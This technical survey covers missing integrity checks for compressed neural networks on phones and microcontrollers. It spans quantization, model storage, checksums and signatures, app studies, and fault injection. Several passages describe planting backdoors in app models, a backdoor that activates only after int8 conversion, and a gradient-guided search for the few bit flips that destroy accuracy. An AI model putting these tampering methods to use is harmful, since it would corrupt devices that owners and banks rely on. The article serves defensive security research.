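# Missing integrity checks in neural networks on phones and edge devices, and the fault attacks they allow

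## How a compressed network is stored and run on a small device

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mainly on learned numbers, called weights and biases. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds biases, and passes the results to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the last layer gives useful answers. The largest networks run in data centres, but small ones run on the device that gathers the data, such as a phone that wakes at a spoken phrase, a doorbell that reports a visitor, or a sensor that detects the sound of a worn bearing. Many of these devices contain a microcontroller, a small, cheap single-chip computer. *TensorFlow Lite Micro* (David, Duke and colleagues, 2020) cites an industry estimate of more than 250 billion microcontrollers worldwide.

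A network must be compressed to fit on a small device, and its numbers then pass through several kinds of memory before the device produces an answer. A fault, which is an unintended change to stored data or to a running computation, can occur at any step. Small devices often run their networks without integrity checks, which test whether data or code has changed since a trusted moment, such as its release by the developer.

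### Quantization and pruning

Developers usually train a network in 32-bit floating-point numbers, a format that covers a huge range by storing an exponent alongside the digits. Quantization stores the same numbers in fewer bits, most often as 8-bit integers (int8), which cuts their size to a quarter and lets the device use cheap integer arithmetic. The scheme in widest use on phones and microcontrollers comes from Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, and rests on one formula:

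r = s(q − z)

Here r is the real value, q the stored integer, s the scale (the size of one step) and z the zero point, the integer that stands for a real value of exactly 0. With a scale of 0.02 and a zero point of 0, a stored 50 means 1.0, and no weight can exceed 127 × 0.02 = 2.54. Converting a real number to an integer means dividing by s, rounding and adding z, and the rounding can move each weight by up to half a step from its trained value.

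Jacob and colleagues used one scale for a whole array of weights. They found that rounding a trained network worked well for large networks but badly for small ones, partly because some channels (groups of weights that each produce one output of a layer) had ranges more than a hundred times wider than others, and a step wide enough for those channels is too coarse for the rest. To remedy this, they imitated the rounding during training. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification*, the current form of the scheme, also allows a separate scale for each channel. It fixes the zero point of weights at 0, which saves a calculation on every input, but lets activations (the values passed between layers) have any zero point from −128 to 127. TensorRT, the chipmaker Nvidia's software for running networks, centres both weights and activations on zero, according to the company's *Working with Quantized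 Types*.

Biases do not shrink to eight bits, and the arithmetic inside a layer explains why. The processor multiplies int8 weights by int8 activations and adds up the products. One product can reach 16,256, so three of them can already overflow a 16-bit register, and the running total therefore needs 32 bits. Write s_w for the scale of the weights, s_x for that of the inputs and s_y for that of the outputs. One unit of the running total then stands for s_w·s_x, and the bias b sits in memory as a 32-bit integer (int32) at exactly that scale, ready for the processor to add:

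q_y = z_y + M [ b + Σ q_w (q_x − z_x) ], where M = s_w·s_x / s_y

If s_w is 0.02 and s_x is 0.05, a bias of 0.75 becomes the integer 750, which does not fit in an int8. Jacob and colleagues gave a second reason for storing biases in a wider format. A single bias enters many outputs of its channel, so a rounding error in it shifts them all in the same direction and does not average out. The extra width takes little storage. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) examined six networks, five for images and one for spoken commands, in which the int8 arrays held between 90.3% and 99.8% of all parameter bits. However, the wider format gives the biases high-order bits, and flipping one of those can do far more harm than a typical flip in a weight.

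The last step of the layer clamps q_y to the int8 range, so anything above 127 becomes 127. However large an error is inside one layer, the next layer receives a value within that range, so a corrupted network generally keeps producing well-formed numbers and does not crash.

Pruning deletes weights that contribute little to the output, which makes the file smaller and lets the device do fewer multiplications. It also removes redundancy. In simulations by Guillemé and colleagues, summarized in *The Weight of a Bit* (Breier, Kučerák and Hou, 2026), more heavily pruned networks were more sensitive to flipped bits.

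### From the developer's file to an answer

A person detector is a small, common example of a network that runs on such devices. A camera takes a picture, and the network classifies whether anyone is in it. Espressif's *Person detection example* supplies a 250-kilobyte int8 version for its ESP32 boards. The *MLPerf Tiny Benchmark* (2021) uses a similar network as a standard test. That network takes up 325 kilobytes and classifies about 86% of its 96-by-96-pixel images correctly. The benchmark accepts accuracy as low as 80%, to allow for quantization and for rounding differences between platforms. Two working devices with the same model may therefore classify a picture differently, so a single odd result does not show that a weight is corrupted.

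The developer first runs the trained network through the converter in TensorFlow Lite, a Google framework now called LiteRT (*EdgeMark*, 2025). The converter, which runs on the developer's computer, quantizes the network and writes a .tflite file. The file uses the FlatBuffers format, which lets a program read the contents without unpacking them. It contains the operations to perform as well as the weights, biases and scales, so an altered file can change both what the device computes and the numbers it computes with. Because conversion changes nearly every number, any reference value for later comparison has to come from the converted file. Anyone who can write to the developer's build computer, or to the place where the file is stored before release, can replace the numbers before a device receives the file.

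The model file is next stored in flash, which keeps its contents without power. Many microcontrollers have no file system, so TensorFlow's *Build and convert models* advises developers to turn the file into a constant array in C and compile it into the program. Espressif's instructions then tell the developer to write the program to the board over a serial port. If the board's maker has left that port open, anyone else with a cable can do the same. Flash cells also lose charge over the years, and a weak cell may eventually read as the opposite bit.

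When the device starts, its program passes the model's memory address to TensorFlow Lite Micro, the version of the framework for microcontrollers. *Flatbuffer Converter Tool*, documentation from another chipmaker, Silicon Labs, describes this argument as a void pointer, which carries no information about what should be at that address. In Google's sample code for a person detector (Google, 2023), the only test of the model data compares the file format's version number with the expected one, so a model with a changed weight passes. A manufacturer may add more checks in a product, but the library does not perform them by default, because David and colleagues designed it on the principle that the model is already in memory and the framework should handle only the calculations.

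The library interprets the model: a general-purpose program reads the list of operations and carries them out one by one. David and colleagues chose this over turning each network into fixed machine code, largely because a developer can then update a model in the field by replacing one file or one stretch of memory. Because the model can change separately from the program, a check on the program no longer covers the model, which needs its own check.

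The detector's weights can stay in flash while it runs. openvela's *Model Conversion and Code Integration*, a guide for developers of small connected devices, presents this as standard practice, because working memory is scarce. The camera picture and the intermediate results go into a fixed block of working memory called the arena, which is 96 kilobytes in Google's sample. The interpreter lays out this block only once, at the start. Breier and colleagues point out that such a fixed layout gives an attacker who injects faults a predictable target. A flipped bit in the arena lasts until the next picture overwrites it or the device restarts, unless it is in the interpreter's own records, which last as long as the interpreter does.

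Data can also be corrupted on its way from flash to the processor. In *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models*, Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues (2021) used a laser to turn chosen 0s into 1s while a 32-bit microcontroller was reading its flash. The stored data remained intact, so a check that reread the flash afterwards would find no error. The experiment used plain test data, not a network, but weights stored in flash take the same route to the processor.

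Then the processor does the arithmetic, and a fault can corrupt the result without changing any stored number. A disturbance may make the processor skip one step of its program (an instruction skip), so that it fails to add a bias or leaves a loop too early. The detector then outputs two bytes, one score for "person" and one for "no person". In Google's specification, the final operation uses a scale of 1/256 and a zero point of −128, so a stored 64 means 0.75. If a fault flips the top bit of that byte, the stored value becomes −64 and the application acts on a score of 0.25.

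### Three classes of device

The ESP32-S3, a chip in several of the boards for which Espressif offers the detector, is typical of the larger microcontrollers. Espressif's *ESP32-S3 Series Datasheet* lists 512 kilobytes of working memory and a clock of up to 240 MHz. Flash and extra memory are on separate chips, and the model crosses the wiring between chips. The ready-made module described in Espressif's *ESP32-S3-WROOM-1 ESP32-S3-WROOM-1U* datasheet has up to 16 megabytes of each. David and colleagues report that a typical microcontroller costs less than a few dollars and that embedded devices sometimes need only a few milliwatts of power. Many microcontrollers run a single program, with a minimal operating system or none. They also tend to be placed where strangers can reach them, such as on outside walls or in fields, or in the homes of customers who may want to tamper with a meter.

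The detector is stored and run differently on a phone, which has gigabytes of working memory, draws watts of power and runs an operating system that keeps apps apart. Following Google's deployment guide for Android, the developer places the .tflite file among the app's own files or delivers the model through the Google Play store. LiteRT can compile the model for the phone's neural accelerator, either in advance or on the phone itself. Compilation produces new bytes, which a check on the original file does not cover. The app then opens the model by its file name, as in Google's sample code, and selects the main processor, the graphics processor or the accelerator. According to the documentation of TFLiteElixir, a third-party library for such models, the loaded model is either a copy from disk or a memory-mapped file, whose pages the operating system loads as the program needs them. In both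 cases the weights end up in the phone's main memory, on the same chips as the data of every other running app. The owner, a thief or a repair shop can physically handle the phone, but other software runs alongside the model whenever it is in use.

Accelerators, also called neural processing units or NPUs, are chips or parts of chips that do little except multiply and add. Some plug into a host computer as a stick or a card. The host's operating system stores the model and sends it to the accelerator, which a person can unplug and take away. Others share a chip with an ordinary processor. According to STMicroelectronics' *STM32N6* product page, the accelerator in the STM32N6 microcontroller performs 600 billion operations per second and averages 3 trillion per second per watt, which implies about 0.2 watts. STMicroelectronics' *Achieve new performance levels in industrial and consumer applications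 with STM32N6* lists 4.2 megabytes of built-in working memory. The trade article *STMicroelectronics' STM32N6 Brings Its In-House Neural-ART NPU to Bear on TinyML* reports that the chip has no built-in flash, so a stored model must sit on a neighbouring chip, and anyone holding the board has access to the connections between the two.

### Accidents and attackers

Some faults occur without an attacker. Particles from cosmic rays or from the chip's own packaging can flip a bit in memory. Transistors slow down as they age, and flash cells wear out with rewriting. Lowering the supply voltage to save power reduces each memory cell's margin for error, and the weakest cells begin to return wrong values. How much these faults matter depends partly on the number format. Breier and colleagues describe radiation tests that Libano and colleagues ran on a reprogrammable chip. A network with 1-bit weights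 was 39% less sensitive to radiation than the full-precision version, but a somewhat larger share of its faults led to a wrong classification.

Attackers cause other faults deliberately. Their methods come from attacks on smartcards and encryption chips, where a well-timed error could expose a secret key or get past a PIN. The cheapest method is a glitch, a brief disturbance of the supply voltage or the clock. Electromagnetic fault injection uses a short magnetic pulse from a coil near the chip, and Breier and colleagues note that it needs neither contact with the circuit nor expensive equipment. A laser costs more but can target a single bit. Rowhammer needs only software, which accesses rows of cells in a computer's main memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows.

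The methods matter less than the position of the person who uses them, and three positions need separate treatment.

An attacker who can edit the model file has the easiest task. This may be an intruder on an update server, someone who repackages and redistributes an app, or an employee with access to the build computer. They don't need to cause a physical fault. They can replace any or all of the numbers in the file and test the result in advance, and the change survives every restart.

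An attacker who runs an ordinary program on the same device has no permission to alter the model and may not have permission to read it. But the attacker's program shares physical memory with the program that runs the model, which is enough for a Rowhammer attack. Abumandour and colleagues assume this kind of attacker, who has worked out the network's structure but not its weights. An attacker can be in this position on phones and on edge computers that serve several users, but not on a microcontroller that runs a single program.

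Anyone holding the device can open the case, attach wires, and apply glitches, magnetic pulses or a laser. Dumont and colleagues stress that makers put networks into large numbers of devices that anyone can physically reach. If the chip's programming port is open, the holder can also rewrite the flash, and so do anything that an attacker who edits the model file can do. These attacks are slow and hard to scale because the attacker works on one device at a time and often needs many attempts.

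### What each kind of check detects

The simplest check is a checksum, a short number that a program computes from the data with simple arithmetic and compares with a stored value. A good 32-bit checksum misses a random corruption about once in four billion cases, so it works well for detecting errors caused by ageing flash memory and noisy cables. It gives almost no protection against an attacker, who can replace the stored checksum along with the data or choose changes that leave the checksum the same.

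A cryptographic hash is also a short number computed from the data, usually 256 bits long, but nobody has a practical way to find a second file with the same hash. It therefore detects deliberate changes as well as accidental ones, provided the reference hash is stored where the attacker cannot overwrite it. A hash stored in the same writable flash as the model protects no better than a checksum.

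Digital signatures remove part of that difficulty. The developer hashes the model and signs the hash with a private key that only the developer holds, and the device verifies the signature with the matching public key. The public key need not be secret, but the device must protect it, and the code that uses it, from replacement. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key approved exactly these bytes, but not that the model is the latest version, since an old release with a known flaw still verifies. Thistle, a security vendor, documents a loader for .tflite files that verifies the signature first and raises an error, without loading the model, if the check fails.

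Error-correcting code (ECC) works in the memory hardware, which stores a few extra bits for each word, commonly 8 for every 64, and uses them to repair one flipped bit or detect two. It is the only one of the four kinds that restores the data. Three or more flips in one word may go undetected or cause the hardware to change the wrong bit. ECC also doesn't protect against someone who edits the file, because the memory computes new check bits for whatever a program writes.

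The timing of an integrity check matters as much as its type. A load-time check runs once, as the model enters memory, and detects edits to the model file. Detecting bits that Rowhammer flips later requires a run-time check, which the device repeats while the model is in use, at the expense of extra time and energy. An instruction skip leaves every stored number correct, so no checksum or hash of the weights can detect it, however often the device computes one.

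Companies encrypt models to stop competitors from copying them. Encryption alone does not protect a model from being changed, though a developer may assume it does. Many methods will decrypt an altered file without any sign that the output is wrong. In counter mode, a common way of encrypting files, flipping one bit of the encrypted model flips the same bit of the decrypted one, so an attacker can alter a weight without being able to read it. Authenticated encryption detects such changes by adding a tag that the device verifies before it uses the data. A signed model, in turn, may still be readable by anyone. Once the device has decrypted its model, the weights are unencrypted in working memory, where a flipped bit does the same damage as in a model that shipped without encryption.

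## Why checks are missing: evidence from shipped apps and devices

Researchers have taken apart tens of thousands of phone apps to find out how developers handle the models inside. Most studied model theft, so they counted how many apps encrypt their models and how many models an outsider can extract anyway. Few studies have tested whether an app would detect a changed weight.

The surveys described here cover phones and tablets, where anyone can download the same app package from a store. To study a doorbell or a meter, a researcher has to extract the program from the hardware, one product at a time. For microcontrollers, the evidence is mostly documentation and sample code.

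### Encrypted and unencrypted models in apps

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) reported an early large count of apps that contain machine-learning models. It covered 46,753 popular Android apps, 12,711 from Google Play and the rest from two Chinese stores, Tencent My App and 360 Mobile Assistant. The researchers' program, ModelXRay, searched each app's compiled libraries for words that indicate a machine-learning framework, such as "tensorflow" or "lstm". It then looked for model files by folder name as well as file ending, because 24 of 100 apps the researchers inspected by hand followed no clear naming convention. The program found both a framework and a model in 1,468 apps, about 3% of the total. In a trial on 219 apps known to use machine learning, it missed 30, all built on uncommon frameworks, so the true number is probably somewhat higher.

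An app counted as protected only if it encrypted its models. ModelXRay checked for encryption by measuring entropy, which is how unpredictable a file's bytes are, up to a maximum of 8 bits per byte. Encrypted data looks random and scores close to 8, while unencrypted models typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5. Sun and colleagues set the threshold at 7.99 and excluded compressed files, which can also score high. By this test, 602 of the 1,468 apps (41%) shipped their models unencrypted. The share of apps that encrypted their models ranged from 26% on Google Play to 66% on 360 Mobile Assistant. The Chinese stores supplied seven-eighths of the machine-learning apps, so the overall figure mostly reflects those stores.

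The 41% is the share of apps containing models that anyone can read, not the share that would run a modified model. An entropy test cannot distinguish authenticated encryption, which detects changes, from encryption that does not. ModelXRay would also count an app as unprotected if it left its model unencrypted but checked the model's hash at every start.

Later surveys were larger but kept the same focus. Li, Dang and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study of AI Techniques in Mobile Applications*, searched 7.26 million Android apps and identified 56,682 that use AI. They applied the same entropy threshold to the models and counted 520 as encrypted. They report this as 0.25%, but 520 of the 23,466 models they say they collected would be 2.2%. Either figure is far below what Sun and colleagues found, though the gap may partly reflect how the studies differed. Li and colleagues counted models rather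 than apps, and almost nine-tenths of their apps came from Google Play, where encryption was already rarest.

Other researchers measured how easily they could take the models. The review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) describes a study that analyzed more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models. In *DeMistify* (2024), Ren, Zuo and colleagues built a tool that finds the model in an app, isolates the code that prepares its inputs and runs it, and generates scripts to reuse both. The tool succeeded on 1,250 of 1,511 widely installed apps, or 83%. In *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps* (2023), Hu, Huang and colleagues extended this kind of study to iPhone apps and fooled several of them by altering the inputs. Those attacks did not change the weights, so they would have worked just as well against an app that verified its model.

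Stealing a model makes it easier to tamper with, because someone with a copy can work out which weights matter and test changes in advance. The attacker still has to get the altered model back into use, which researchers have attempted in a few studies.

### Altered models put back into use

*THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that adds a watermark to the model in an app, a hidden behaviour that lets the owner recognize a stolen copy. The tool extracts the model, edits some weights so that secret inputs produce prearranged outputs, and rebuilds the app around the new file. An attacker who plants a backdoor follows much the same steps, and the tool computes its new weights with methods from backdoor research. It succeeded on 327 of 403 apps from Google Play.

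The researchers describe .tflite models as read-only because the framework runs them but offers no way to edit them. Their tool got around this by generating code from the format's published schema, which describes how the file is laid out. That code could read a model and write it out again. Anyone willing to write such a tool can therefore get around the restriction.

In *SoK*, a review of attacks and defences for AI on phones, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attribute the watermarking tool's failures to apps that resist repackaging and to unfamiliar decryption routines, neither of which checks the weights. This suggests that weight checks are rare, but the evidence is indirect, because an app that hashes its model at start-up can be rebuilt as easily as any other and would reject the new model only when someone ran the app.

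The same review lists attacks in which researchers made harmful changes to models. DeepPayload adds a branch to the network that detects a trigger in the input image and changes the output when the trigger appears. TYPHON rewrites selected weights without retraining and can either lower the model's accuracy or plant a backdoor. Ma and colleagues built a backdoor that is inactive in the full-precision network and becomes active when a developer converts the weights to int8. A hash would not detect this backdoor, because the harmful weights are already in the file when the developer computes the reference value.

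*Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of integrity, using models built into Apple's operating systems. The researchers collected 1,137 model and weight files from system releases and devices. They then edited two models on a virtual iPhone that they had jailbroken, removing Apple's restrictions to gain full control of it. One model, which decides how to present suggestions, has a 208-byte weight file. Changing four weights (16 bytes) reversed its output on seven of eight test inputs and produced a tie on the eighth. In the other model, a 64-byte change reversed the result on every test input. Both altered models loaded normally, and the researchers found no checksum, signature or other test of the weights in the code they inspected.

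This result has several limits. The four weights were 32-bit numbers, which an attacker can set to values far outside the range of an int8 weight. The researchers loaded the models themselves and did not observe any of the phone's own services acting on a false prediction. More importantly, Apple keeps these models on a sealed, read-only part of storage, and the device verifies the seal when it starts. The researchers had to suspend the seal to edit the models, so their test could not have revealed a check that the file system makes while the seal is active. Restarting the device restored the seal and the original predictions. They conclude that on an ordinary iPhone, even an attacker with administrator rights could read these models but not rewrite them.

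### Where existing protection stops

Android already has one strong integrity check for models shipped inside apps. It verifies the developer's signature on an app's package when it installs or updates the app, and the signature covers the whole package, including any model inside. If someone alters a weight on the way to the phone without re-signing the package, the installation fails. An attacker can sign the altered package with their own key, and that signature is valid, but Android will not install the package as an update to the original app.

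An app's package signature does not cover a model that the app downloads later. Google's Firebase and Apple's Core ML both support such downloads, and Sun and colleagues note that developers using other frameworks can add the feature in a few lines of code, which made apps that download models hard to count. Running tens of thousands of apps to see what they downloaded was impractical, and developers routinely obfuscate their code. The researchers therefore counted apps that contained a machine-learning library but no model, reasoning that these apps must download one, and found 109. This count excludes apps that ship with a model and later replace it, and it may include some that ship with models ModelXRay failed to recognize.

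A developer can protect a downloaded model well, with a signature or with a hash stored inside the signed app, but Sun and colleagues did not measure how many of the 109 verify what they download. Agyemang and colleagues did not test this either. They assumed that Apple's signed deliveries were authentic and did not study interception of the downloads, although Apple delivers some models separately, to a location outside the sealed volume.

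If the model format required a valid signature, it would not matter how the file reached the device. TensorFlow Lite's format does not require one, since Google's sample code checks only the version number before running a model. Thistle's separate loader adds the missing verification. In Agyemang and colleagues' test, Core ML did not enforce a signature on the weights and loaded edited files as long as their layout was valid.

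Protection also ends once a model is in memory. Sun and colleagues ran 29 apps with encrypted models and copied the decrypted model out of memory in 18 of them. (They report this as 66%, but 18 of 29 is 62%.) For 12 of the 15 apps they describe individually, they captured the model just before the app freed the memory holding it. The weights had been in memory unencrypted since the app loaded them, and a load-time check would not detect changes made during that time.

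### Reasons for the gap

The simplest explanation for the missing checks is that companies lose money when somebody copies a model, while the harm from a corrupted one is harder to see. Sun and colleagues estimated that a thief saves about $772,000 in development costs, and they quote licence fees of $50,000 to $200,000 a year for one supplier's face-recognition software. Some suppliers run a check before their software decrypts a model, but it verifies the customer's licence rather than the model.

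Research has also prioritised preventing theft over preventing tampering. Huang, Zheng and colleagues list 26 defences and credit all of them with hindering theft, but only one, MMGuard, with stopping changes to weights, although they mention integrity checks in a few of the others. MMGuard ties a model to its app and verifies the model's hash at start-up. It worked on 37 of 43 apps and added an average of 449 milliseconds to their start-up time. However, the check runs inside the app, so a person who repackages the app can remove it.

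Many developers also seem unaware of the problem or unsure what to do about it. Sun and colleagues contacted 12 large vendors whose models they had obtained, and five replied. One had not known that its models could leak, and another had not known what harm a leak could do. Two said they had no practical way to protect their models, and one of those was waiting for better hardware. The fifth, which already encrypted its models, began internal discussions about doing more. Five replies are a small sample, and they concern only theft. Sun and colleagues did not ask about tampering, but a vendor that has not considered whether outsiders can read its model has probably not considered whether they can change it.

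Tight memory and energy budgets are a weak explanation for missing checks on phones. MMGuard's half-second delay occurs only once per launch and includes more work than computing a hash. Agyemang and colleagues timed Apple's text-message filters at up to 52 milliseconds per message and argue that verifying a model when it loads would not be the bottleneck, though they did not time a hash. Budgets matter more on a battery-powered microcontroller, especially for checks it would have to repeat while running.

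Cost is a better explanation for missing ECC. ECC adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data, which requires an eighth more storage, and makers of cheap devices commonly leave it out of the main memory. The app surveys cannot show how common this is among devices that run neural networks, because they examined software.

Another reason is that the software that runs the models tends to be written as if every model file were well formed. Agyemang and colleagues found that Apple's own hand-gesture model crashes any program that loads it through the public interface, as it did in all four attempts on a current iPad. The library reads rows of weights past the end of the file, and the researchers observed no effective test of where the file ends. Apple reproduced the crash and replied that it does not cross a security boundary, since a program can only crash itself this way, and the researchers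 agree. Still, a library that does not check a model against the length of its file is unlikely to compare the weights with a reference value.

Responsibility for protecting a model is also split among several companies. App developers often buy a finished model from a specialist and use it without examining it. In Sun and colleagues' survey, 81 apps contained the same model from the Chinese company SenseTime for testing whether a live person is in front of the camera. More than 79% of apps built on SenseTime's framework encrypted their models, compared with about 20% of those built on TensorFlow. Sun and colleagues think this is partly because only some frameworks include encryption. If so, developers mostly use whatever protection their supplier provides, and the same would apply to integrity checks. The supplier knows the correct weights, but the developer controls the app and may never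 have tested the weights. The phone's maker may then compile the model into a form that neither has seen.

The split matters most where the model is supposed to check the phone's owner. Sun and colleagues found liveness detection in 872 apps, and more than 100 apps used on-device models for banking or loans. If such an app trusts the result computed on the phone, a fraudster only needs to alter the model on their own phone. The bank bears the loss, although it may not have made the model or chosen how the app loads it.

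Some models are also meant to change. Across Apple's systems, Agyemang and colleagues found 11 copies of three models that the phone is allowed to retrain on its owner's data. A fixed hash would reject a legitimately retrained model, so the device would have to compute and protect a new reference value after each retraining. The researchers point out that retraining and tampering look the same in the model file.

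Engineers may also believe that quantized models tolerate errors well enough to make checks unnecessary. This belief has some basis, because int8 weights have a limited range and each layer clamps its outputs. The vendors' replies to Sun and colleagues are not evidence for or against this explanation, because the vendors were asked about model theft. A survey of developers would be needed to learn how common the belief is.

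### Corrupted models in the field

The app surveys examined model files as developers released them and did not check whether the copies on people's phones had later gone wrong. The attacks that Huang, Zheng and colleagues catalogue are demonstrations by researchers, so they do not show how often criminals or memory faults alter models.

Public reports would also be a poor guide, because a corrupted model rarely crashes, and the device's owner may blame a few more wrong answers on a mediocre product. If the fault was in working memory, restarting the device removes both the fault and the evidence. A device that never verifies its model also records no failed checks, so nobody would compare the weights with the original unless the manufacturer already suspected them.

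A lack of reports would be some evidence against frequent and severe failures. If corruption regularly reduced popular apps to chance accuracy, customers would complain and somebody would investigate, particularly when dozens of apps share one model. But a lack of reports would be almost no evidence against rare faults, small losses of accuracy, or a backdoor that acts only on a trigger the attacker chose.

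Researchers could count damaged models on phones in daily use by comparing hashes, which takes no new technology. They would need the developers' original files and permission to read the models on the phones. Agyemang and colleagues compared hashes and found that four of six message-filter models from an iPhone X matched, byte for byte, files on a much newer system. Li and colleagues used hashes to identify 175 apps that contained a public model under another name. Neither group was looking for corruption, and in the second study a copy with one flipped bit would not have matched.

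## What calculation and simulation show about a flipped bit

Simulation is the easiest way to find out how a corrupted number affects a network. A researcher loads the model on an ordinary computer, changes a stored bit, runs the model on labelled test data and compares its accuracy with the intact model's. The test needs no physical fault, so the researcher can repeat it for millions of bits. Much of the outcome follows from arithmetic, because the effect of a flip depends on the number format.

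### One value in three formats

Suppose a parameter has the value 0.05, and number its bits from 0 at the low end.

A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 bits for the digits. A parameter of 0.05 is 1.6 × 2^−5. The format adds 127 to the exponent before storing it, so the exponent field contains 122, or 01111010 in binary. The leftmost of those bits, bit 30, is worth 128. Flipping it from 0 to 1 raises the exponent from −5 to 123, and the parameter becomes 1.6 × 2^123, about 1.7 × 10^37. The largest value any other single flip can produce is 0.8, from bit 25. Bits 26 to 29 are already 1, so flipping one of them shrinks the parameter towards zero. *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) found this pattern in the biases of a network that labels every pixel of an image. Flips in bits 26 to 29 caused no errors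 in the output, but flips in bit 25 did.

An int8 weight with a scale of 0.01 stores 0.05 as the integer 5. Two's complement, the usual format for signed integers, gives the top bit (the sign bit) a value of −128, so flipping it turns 5 into −123 and the weight into −1.23. *SANAI* (2026) explains that, in general, flipping bit j moves the integer by 2^j, and flipping the sign bit moves the weight by half its range. A single flip can therefore move this weight by at most 1.28.

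A bias in the same layer is a 32-bit integer. If the layer's inputs have a scale of 0.02, the bias has a scale of 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, so a bias of 0.05 is stored as 250. Flipping bit 30 adds 2^30 steps and raises the bias by about 215,000.

An accidental fault hits a random bit, so the average matters as well as the worst case. For an n-bit integer with scale s, the mean squared change from one flip at a random position is

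(s²/n) (1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4^(n−1)) = s² (4^n − 1) / 3n

The root-mean-square change from a random bit flip is about 0.52 for the weight and about 88,000 for the bias. The top bit alone contributes three-quarters of the mean square in both cases, so a typical flip changes the value much less than these averages suggest. With fewer bits, a random flip is more likely to hit an important one, and *MCEL* (2026) points out that low-bit formats also have larger steps relative to their range. A 1-bit weight can only be −1 or +1, so every flip changes it by 2. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) notes that this is a large change compared with a flip in the lowest bit of an int8 weight, but 1-bit weights have no equivalent of a floating-point exponent bit, which can make a value enormous when flipped.

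The layer limits the effect of these changes by clamping its outputs to the int8 range. Suppose the outputs have a scale of 0.05, and so span 12.75. The flipped weight adds −1.28 times its input to the running total. If the input's zero point is −128, the input is at most 5.1, so the total moves by at most 6.5, about half the output range. It doesn't move when the input is 0. The flipped bias moves the total by 215,000, but the clamp holds the output at the end of its range.

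A bias is added to every output of its channel, so even with clamping, a large error in the bias holds the whole channel at one end of its range, whatever the input is. A flip in bit 16 already moves the bias by 13.1, more than the full output range, so a flip in any of the upper 16 bits has much the same effect. *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (2025) reports such a plateau in pruned networks with integer parameters. The damage stopped growing at bit 17 in one network and at bit 19 in two others.

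Many floating-point networks have no such upper limit. Their layers commonly end in ReLU, which replaces negative values with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. If a flipped bit changes a weight to 1.7 × 10^37, multiplying it by an input above 20 gives a product too large for the format to represent, and everything computed from that product is meaningless.

### Single flips in floating-point networks

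Before 2019, researchers mostly believed that networks tolerate damage well. Qin and colleagues had corrupted 2,600 of a network's 2.5 million parameters with random errors, and it lost no more than 5% of its accuracy. Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, looked at the worst case instead. They flipped single bits in 19 image classifiers and measured the relative accuracy drop:

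(accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

The researchers called a parameter vulnerable if flipping at least one of its bits caused a drop of more than 0.1. They tried every bit in eight small networks that recognize handwritten digits. For the largest network, with 138 million parameters, the same procedure would have taken about 942 days, so they flipped only the top exponent bit in random samples of 20,000 parameters.

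In 18 of the 19 networks, between 40% and 51% of the parameters were vulnerable, and most networks had at least one parameter where a single flip reduced accuracy by more than 90%. The share is close to half because a huge negative weight usually produces a huge negative value, which ReLU turns into 0, so mainly the positive weights are dangerous. In the remaining network, the researchers had replaced ReLU with a function that lets negative values through, and 99% of the parameters were vulnerable, which supports this explanation.

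The direction of the flip also mattered. In the five networks where Hong and colleagues counted directions, every harmful flip turned a 0 into a 1. The top exponent bit is 0 in any number smaller than 2, and trained weights are rarely larger. Abumandour (2024), in *Resilient Neural Networks at the Edge*, found 13 exceptions among the 221,794 parameters of one floating-point network. In such parameters, flipping the top exponent bit makes the number tiny, while flips in the four bits below it become dangerous, as *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* reports for a layer with unusually large values.

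An attacker who flips the top exponent bit of a random parameter in the 138-million-parameter network succeeds 42% of the time. Hong and colleagues put the chance at only 1.3% per flip if the bit is also random, since just one bit in 32 matters. A few dozen random flips may still be enough. The researchers simulated an attacker who can't control where the flips land, using published records of how 12 memory modules respond to Rowhammer. The attacker did serious damage in an average of 15.6 out of 25 runs per module, from 24 on the most susceptible module to 1 on one of the least susceptible. Only 6 of the 300 runs crashed the program.

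The same researchers tested two ways of limiting the damage. Capping each activation at 6 cut the share of vulnerable parameters in a small network from 50% to 1.4%, without reducing accuracy when they trained the network with the cap. Adding the cap to a large network already trained without it cut the share from 47% to 2.8%, but also lowered accuracy from 57% to 40%. Capping each layer's activations at the highest value the layer normally produces preserved accuracy and left 5.3% of the parameters vulnerable.

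Hong and colleagues also converted a digit recognizer to 8-bit integers, and none of its 62,600 parameters was vulnerable any longer. This is the best early evidence that quantized networks withstand errors, but it comes from one small network and covers only single flips. They also describe converting the parameters in all layers to integers between 0 and 255. If that included the biases, the network lacked the 32-bit biases that a phone or microcontroller would store.

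### Searching for the most harmful bits

Rakin, He and Fan (2019) showed in *Bit-Flip Attack* that a short series of well-chosen flips can also ruin a quantized network. Their method, progressive bit search, relies on the gradient, which measures how fast the network's error grows as a number changes. The search uses the gradient, which training uses to reduce the error, to find the bits whose flips would increase it most. The program picks the most promising bit in each layer, tests each flip separately on a small set of images, and keeps the most harmful one. It then repeats the process on the damaged network.

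On ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier with 93 million bits of int8 weights, flipping 13 selected bits reduced accuracy from about 70% to 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 categories. Flipping 100 random bits reduced accuracy by less than 1%. A claim that quantized models are robust therefore means little unless it specifies how the bits are chosen. Worn flash cells and cosmic rays flip bits regardless of their importance, while an attacker with a copy of the model can choose which bits to target.

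The search is powerful because a wrong value in an early layer enters many later sums, and each further flip compounds the damage. Hector, Moëllic and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Evaluating the Bit-Flip Attack Against Deep Neural Networks*, recorded where the flips fell in ResNet-20, a smaller network of the same family. The first seven layers received half of the flips and accounted for 73% of the damage, while the final layer received 5% of the flips and accounted for 1% of the damage.

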